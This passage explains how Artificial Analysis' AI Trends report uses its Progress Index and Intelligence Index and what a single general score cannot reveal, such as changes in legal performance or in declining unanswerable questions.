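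Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index for charts that cover long periods, such as the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, and the Intelligence Index to compare the current leaders. It also charts how the cost of reaching a given Progress Index level has changed, but it still measures that cost as the average for an Intelligence Index task, so the trend depends partly on which tasks the company counted.

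The Progress Index allows comparisons over time only for general capability. It has no scale for law, medicine or any of the other four fields, and because it gives each model a single number, it can't show that a new release has become better at office work but worse at declining questions it can't answer. A law firm comparing a new model's performance at law with that of the one it chose in July still needs scores for both from the same version of the Legal Index, or a test of its own.
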